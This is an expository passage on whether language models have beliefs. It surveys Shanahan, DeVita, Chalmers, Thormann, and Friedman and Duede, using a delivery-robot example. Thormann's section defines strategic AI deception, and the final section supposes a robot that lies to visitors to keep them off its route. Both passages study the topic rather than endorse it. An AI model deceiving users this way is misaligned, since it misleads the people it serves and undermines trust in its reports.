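Researchers could run that test on the screening model and report the result without mentioning belief. They could say that editing one state changed the recommendation at the 10% threshold but not at 5%, 20% or 33%. Some philosophers think people should describe AI systems only this way. Others would keep the word "belief", and still others would replace it with a weaker one.

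Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gave an early but moderate warning about words such as "knows" and "believes". The published version allows that people can harmlessly say their watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, since nobody then asks the watch to try harder. Such talk is riskier with language models because they often behave so much like people.

Shanahan holds that nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can update them in response to evidence from the world. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks a simple chatbot, and both say Burundi. Bob could check a map or argue the point with somebody. The bare model inside the chatbot only predicts which words are likely to come next, and Shanahan holds that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing where Burundi is. On his account, the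 word "belief" becomes less misleading when the model is part of a larger system that looks things up, uses a camera or controls a robot. Many current systems search the web or run code and respond to what they find, so by Shanahan's condition there is less reason for caution in applying the word to them than to the chatbot.

### DeVita's replacement

In May 2026, DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argued for new terms. The argument has roughly three steps:

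1. Words like "believe" and "know" normally describe living creatures with minds and brains, so people who apply them to an AI system imply that it has the same kinds of states.
2. AI systems don't have the biology, motives or intentions behind those states. The evidence shows only that they contain information and use it to turn a query into an output.
3. Explanations of what they do should therefore describe the information and what happens to it, in words that don't come from psychology.

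DeVita adds that people evolved to work out what other people are thinking, and that this ability misleads them when a chatbot triggers it. Philosophers also disagree about what belief is, and that disagreement carries over when people apply the word to AI systems.

The proposed substitutes are diagrams called cognitive graphs. Writing $Q$ for a query, $I$ for the system's information base and $O$ for its output, the graphs for the counterparts of knowledge, belief and desire are

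$$\text{K-state: } Q\to I\to O,\qquad \text{B-state: } Q\to I\to O+C,\qquad \text{D-state: } Q\to I\times\Omega\to O_{\text{best}}.$$

$C$ is a certainty between 0 and 1, and $\Omega$ ranks the possible outputs relative to some goal. For the query "What colour is the sky?", each possible answer corresponds to a set of ways the world might be, and the system uses its information to narrow them down. In a K-state, one answer is left, and it is true. In a B-state, several are left, each with a probability. In a D-state, the system returns the answer it ranks highest.

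Suppose a visitor asks the delivery robot whether the door is open, and it answers "open" with a certainty of 0.8. DeVita would say the robot is in a B-state, and others would say it has a credence of 0.8 that the door is open. Unlike a credence, the B-state specifies that the robot was answering a question and drew the answer from its information base. Any further difference depends on what $C$ is. If $C$ is the number the robot reports, the B-state describes only its answer, and a robot that says 0.8 but acts as if the door were locked is in the same B-state as one that acts on what it says. If $C$ is a number inside the robot that also guides its actions, little would change except the name, because researchers would have to find and test that number just as they would a credence.

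The graphs also don't easily account for action. On most mornings the robot goes to the door without being asked anything. Even if we treat "which route?" as the query and let a D-state rank the two routes, the ranking should depend on how likely the door is to be open, and the graphs include no rule for combining the certainty in a B-state with the ranking in a D-state. The formula for expected time, $10-8p$, is such a rule, but it requires a credence for $p$.

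The K-state is too easy to get into. A robot whose information base contains only the sentence "the door is open" would be in a K-state whenever the door was open and someone asked about it, even though the sentence would be true only by coincidence.

It is also unclear where a real network stores its information base. DeVita derives it from training data but compares it to the running total of activations, which exists only while the model processes a text. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* places inactive beliefs in the weights and active judgments in the activations. DeVita leaves it to experimenters to connect the graphs to real networks, and would be glad if the graphs fit with explanations that use belief-like terms.

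### One state, many uses

Belief talk is useful partly because it is short. Suppose the robot can learn that the door is open in four ways (the lamp, a draught, a radio message, or somebody walking through) and uses this information in five jobs. Linking every source directly to every job takes 20 entries. Linking each source to the belief that the door is open, and that belief to each job, takes only nine. Another sensor would add five entries to the first list but only one to the second.

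*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) makes a related point about causes. If List raises an arm to vote yes in a committee, the cause worth citing is the intention to vote yes. Without that intention the arm would have stayed down, and in other similar circumstances the same intention would have raised it. The exact state of List's brain is too specific to explain this, just as the stockbroker's exact finger movements were in Dennett's example. People also usually want to know why a system did one thing rather than another, such as why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction. "It took the road to be clear" answers that question in a way that a printout of activations doesn't.

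Chalmers gives similar reasons in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. An explanation in terms of algorithms alone may be too hard for people to follow, may not show why the system acted, and may miss generalisations. Chalmers accepts that such an explanation will often give better predictions, and thinks there is room for both algorithmic and propositional explanations.

Those who want to replace the word can reasonably reply that the four sources affect "a state carrying information about the door", which affects the five jobs, so their list also has nine entries. These arguments therefore support describing a system at a higher level than its activations, but they don't show that the description has to mention belief.

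The neutral description does leave out the attitude. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when a system represents a whole proposition, it might only be supposing it, as the robot does when it compares its routes.

### Deep and shallow concepts

The claim that belief words bring human psychology with them is more convincing for some words than for others. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) calls a psychological concept deep if it applies only to systems that work in a particular way inside, and shallow if its application depends mostly on what they do. Mental imagery is fairly deep. Some people who report having no mental images still do well at tasks such as rotating objects in their heads, and we say they manage without imagery rather than with an unusual kind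 of it. Nausea is deep too, because it involves particular bodily functions.

Belief looks shallower, since people usually attribute it from long-run behaviour. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against farming animals, we say they believe eating meat is wrong without checking how their brain stores this. Ordinary verbs show a similar distinction. People say that aeroplanes fly, though not as birds do, but few say that submarines swim.

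If this is right, DeVita's argument is weakest when applied to belief. One of DeVita's main examples is a claim by Anthropic researchers that a model has "functional emotions", and emotions are among the deeper concepts. Someone could object to that phrase and still say that the model believes Paris is in France.

Not everyone agrees that belief is shallow. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* mentions an account on which contrary evidence makes believers uncomfortable and beliefs get stronger if left alone. Language models probably don't have states like that, but a theory of *human* belief may include features that other believers lack. Insects and vertebrates detect light with different kinds of cell, and biologists who study vision across animal species need a concept that covers both. Whether human beliefs and the states of language models have enough in common to be worth studying together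 is still an open question, and partly an empirical one.

The same paper argues, much as Dennett did about the Martians, that describing a language model as "just" predicting the next word doesn't rule out its having beliefs, just as a full description of humans in terms of neurons wouldn't rule out human beliefs.

### Quasi-beliefs

Some philosophers try to keep what is useful about belief without the human connotations. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term quasi-belief. A system has a quasi-belief that the door is open if interpreting the system as believing this makes sense of its behaviour and helps to predict it. Interpretivists define belief itself this way, so the term quasi-belief lets people use their definition without claiming that it captures real belief. In a lecture in May 2026, Chalmers called language models "at least" quasi-agents,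 which leaves open whether they are more than that.

Chalmers's broader category of generalised propositional attitudes includes states that work like beliefs or goals but don't require a mind, and states with contents that no sentence expresses well, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings. A thermostat may represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal that it be at 70. Chalmers hopes that researchers can eventually build a "thought logger", which would record a system's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, one entry might be the judgment, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win.

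New names such as "quasi-belief" don't remove the difficulties of finding out what a system believes. Robots A and B take the same routes but have opposite opinions about the door, so a thought logger that saw only their routes couldn't tell which opinion to record for each robot. Chalmers would let the logger use the robots' internal states, which might make it possible to tell.

DeVita thinks quasi-beliefs are too thin, because an AI system might have rich states of its own that an observer would miss by looking only for behaviour like a believer's. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects instead that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual belief. They don't have to decide this to predict the robot's route, but they might have to if they were asking what people owe to it. Chalmers suspects that there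 are several concepts of belief and that arguments over which is the real one are partly about words.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, gives the middle position more exact definitions. Suppose a system can be in a state $B(p)$ and a state $D(q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are propositions. These are a "g-belief" that $p$ and a "g-desire" that $q$ if they meet two conditions:

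1. Together, they have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about $q$ if $p$ is true.
2. The system could have a different g-belief with the same g-desire, or a different g-desire with the same g-belief, and either change could make it behave differently.

Thormann uses "function" roughly as Dretske and Millikan did, to mean that the states exist because they have these effects. A table's four legs make it stable so that people can sit at it, but the table doesn't g-believe anything, because it can't remove a leg to serve a different goal, such as making people leave. An animal's alarm call fails the second condition if it always makes the others run. An adjustable thermostat meets that condition, but its g-beliefs are only about temperature.

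G-beliefs don't have to be very accurate. A model trained to please its users might have the false g-belief that all their ideas are brilliant. This would still be a g-belief because it did what training had selected it to do.

Thormann uses these terms to say when a system deceives someone strategically. The system must cause the other party to g-believe something false while g-believing the opposite itself. It must also g-desire that the other party believe the falsehood and g-believe that its behaviour will bring this about, and these states must cause the behaviour. A thermostat can't do this because it has no g-beliefs about what anyone else believes.

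In one of Thormann's cases, a model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, although there isn't one. When a user asks about it, the model says it exists and links to a forum. Suppose the model also aims to please its users and does so by backing up its answers. It has then caused the user to believe something false, and doing so served its goal. A definition of deception that required only these two things would count the answer as deceptive. Thormann counts it as a mistake, because the model g-believes what it says.

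A bare list of influences can't separate lies from mistakes, because it would include the forum posts, the question, the answer and perhaps the effect of earlier users' approval, but not what the model took to be true. DeVita's B-state doesn't help if researchers infer it from the answer. Someone who prefers to talk about information could add that one state has the function of matching the world and that the system can use it for several goals. That would separate lies from mistakes, but the state they described would be a g-belief.

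Thormann's second condition may be too easy to meet. A robot with one rule for parcels and another for keys would have a g-belief about the door if both rules used the same "red lamp" state, even though it would have no rule for a third job. A system could therefore meet the definition with a few fixed tricks, without the ability to adapt to its victims that Thormann says makes strategic deceivers especially dangerous. Thormann accepts that a system might be able to deceive only about the moves in one game, so how dangerous a system is depends on the range of its g-beliefs as well as on whether it has any.

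### Starting from behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers can find beliefs by looking inside a model first. They point out that a proposition a model merely accepts would also affect its output, could turn up in many subjects and might be fairly coherent with other propositions. So a state could satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. The usual way to tell belief from acceptance is to vary the evidence and the stakes, and training a probe on sentences labelled true or false does neither. Results can also depend on the concepts researchers start with. In work on Othello, probes for black and white squares gave very different results from probes based on the player's point of view.

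Friedman and Duede would start by watching what a model does across many kinds of conversation. They suggest varying its training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They borrow the approach from neuroscience. Researchers had studied in detail how some weakly electric fish respond to signals that cover their whole body. They didn't realise that prey produces much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunting. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism in the fish that they would otherwise have missed.

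Their complaint is fair when a probe is used alone, but researchers can also vary the stakes while they read a state. Suppose the caretaker gives the delivery robot medicine to carry, the lamp doesn't change, and the robot takes a different route. Behaviour alone would show only the change of route. If the robot's "door" state moves towards "locked" as soon as the medicine is on board, the state looks like acceptance. If it stays where it was, it is a better candidate for belief, and something else must have changed the route, such as how much a delay would matter.

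Friedman and Duede want work on models' internals to continue, with observed behaviour suggesting what to look for. They say researchers could do much of this while broadly setting aside whether models have mental states. That amounts to dropping the word "belief" for many purposes without replacing it. They also mention philosophers who think people attribute beliefs partly to shape behaviour, since someone we describe as believing something comes under pressure to act accordingly. Friedman and Duede don't object to attributing beliefs to AI systems for this purpose, if it works.

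### Whose belief it would be

Suppose five delivery robots in one building run the same language model, and each keeps a record of its own conversations. The caretaker tells the first robot that the door is locked. It would be wrong to say that the model now believes this, because the other four robots run it too and will still treat the door as unlocked. But all five may have learned in training that a green lamp usually means a door is unlocked.

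Congdon lists Chalmers's candidates for what we talk to when we talk to an AI system: the trained model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of it, and a thread, which links the instances that handle one conversation. Chalmers favours entities tied to a conversation's memory. This view fits what the first robot learned from the caretaker, and the finding that a model's opinion about a case partly depends on the reasoning it has just written. It fits less well with what the robots learned in training, which all the threads share. The simplest solution is to say that each thread has both beliefs, one because of the weights and the other because of its conversation.

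Hardware is a poor candidate for the thing that has the belief, since the company running the model may move a conversation from one machine to another between messages. List argues similarly that free will belongs to the whole system rather than the device that runs it, just as people make choices and their brains do not.

Congdon thinks the search for where the interlocutor physically exists is fruitless. But anyone who wants to know whether a robot lied has to decide which system holds the belief. If one robot tells a visitor that the door is open, it isn't lying just because another robot has been told it's closed. Replacing "belief" with "information" doesn't avoid the question, because we would still have to say where the information is.

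A persona is another candidate. Suppose a visitor asks the first robot to talk like a pirate who thinks every door in the building leads to the sea. The pirate's opinion predicts what the robot will say, but presumably not where it will take its parcels. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes a real case in which Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine. The model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". It had no body, so it would have been a mistake to expect the delivery to happen as described.

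A stronger view is that *all* of a model's beliefs belong to characters it plays. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* objects that we can usually predict a character because an author or actor with real beliefs is behind it. Perhaps training on human writing is enough to produce a convincing character with nobody behind it. The paper compares this to a parlour game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, yet the story still more or less makes sense. According to the paper, this describes early models well, because they drifted from one voice to another, but not assistants that take in new information and keep working towards a goal. A reasonable rule is to attribute a belief to the persona if it predicts only what the persona says, and to the thread running the persona if it also predicts what the system does with its tools.

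### One robot, described twice

Suppose the delivery robot's lamp is red and the door is locked. The robot takes the detour and tells a visitor along the way, "The door is open." When the lamp is green, the robot goes to the door and tells visitors that the door is locked.

An engineer who avoids the word "belief" finds a number in the robot's memory that is negative when the camera detects red and positive when it detects green. A negative number sends the robot round the detour and makes it say "open". A positive one sends it to the door and makes it say "locked". When the engineer changes the number by hand, both the route and the words change. This account explains everything the robot has done so far.

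A bystander says that the robot believes the door is locked and is lying because it wants to keep visitors off its route. This explanation makes predictions that the engineer's description doesn't. If the visitor is already walking away, the robot should have no reason to speak. If the caretaker gives it the job of showing visitors the quickest way, it should start telling the truth.

The bystander could be wrong, though. Somebody may have swapped two recordings when installing the robot's voice, so that it plays "open" when it should play "locked". The engineer's account of the number and its effects would be the same, but the robot wouldn't be trying to mislead anyone. Giving the robot the new job would show the difference, because a robot with swapped recordings would keep sending visitors the wrong way.

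The bystander's description also leaves out a lot that the engineer knows. It omits the robot's dependence on the lamp, so a reader couldn't predict that a green lantern beside a locked door would fool the robot. It also omits where in the robot the recordings are, which someone will need to know if they do turn out to be the problem.
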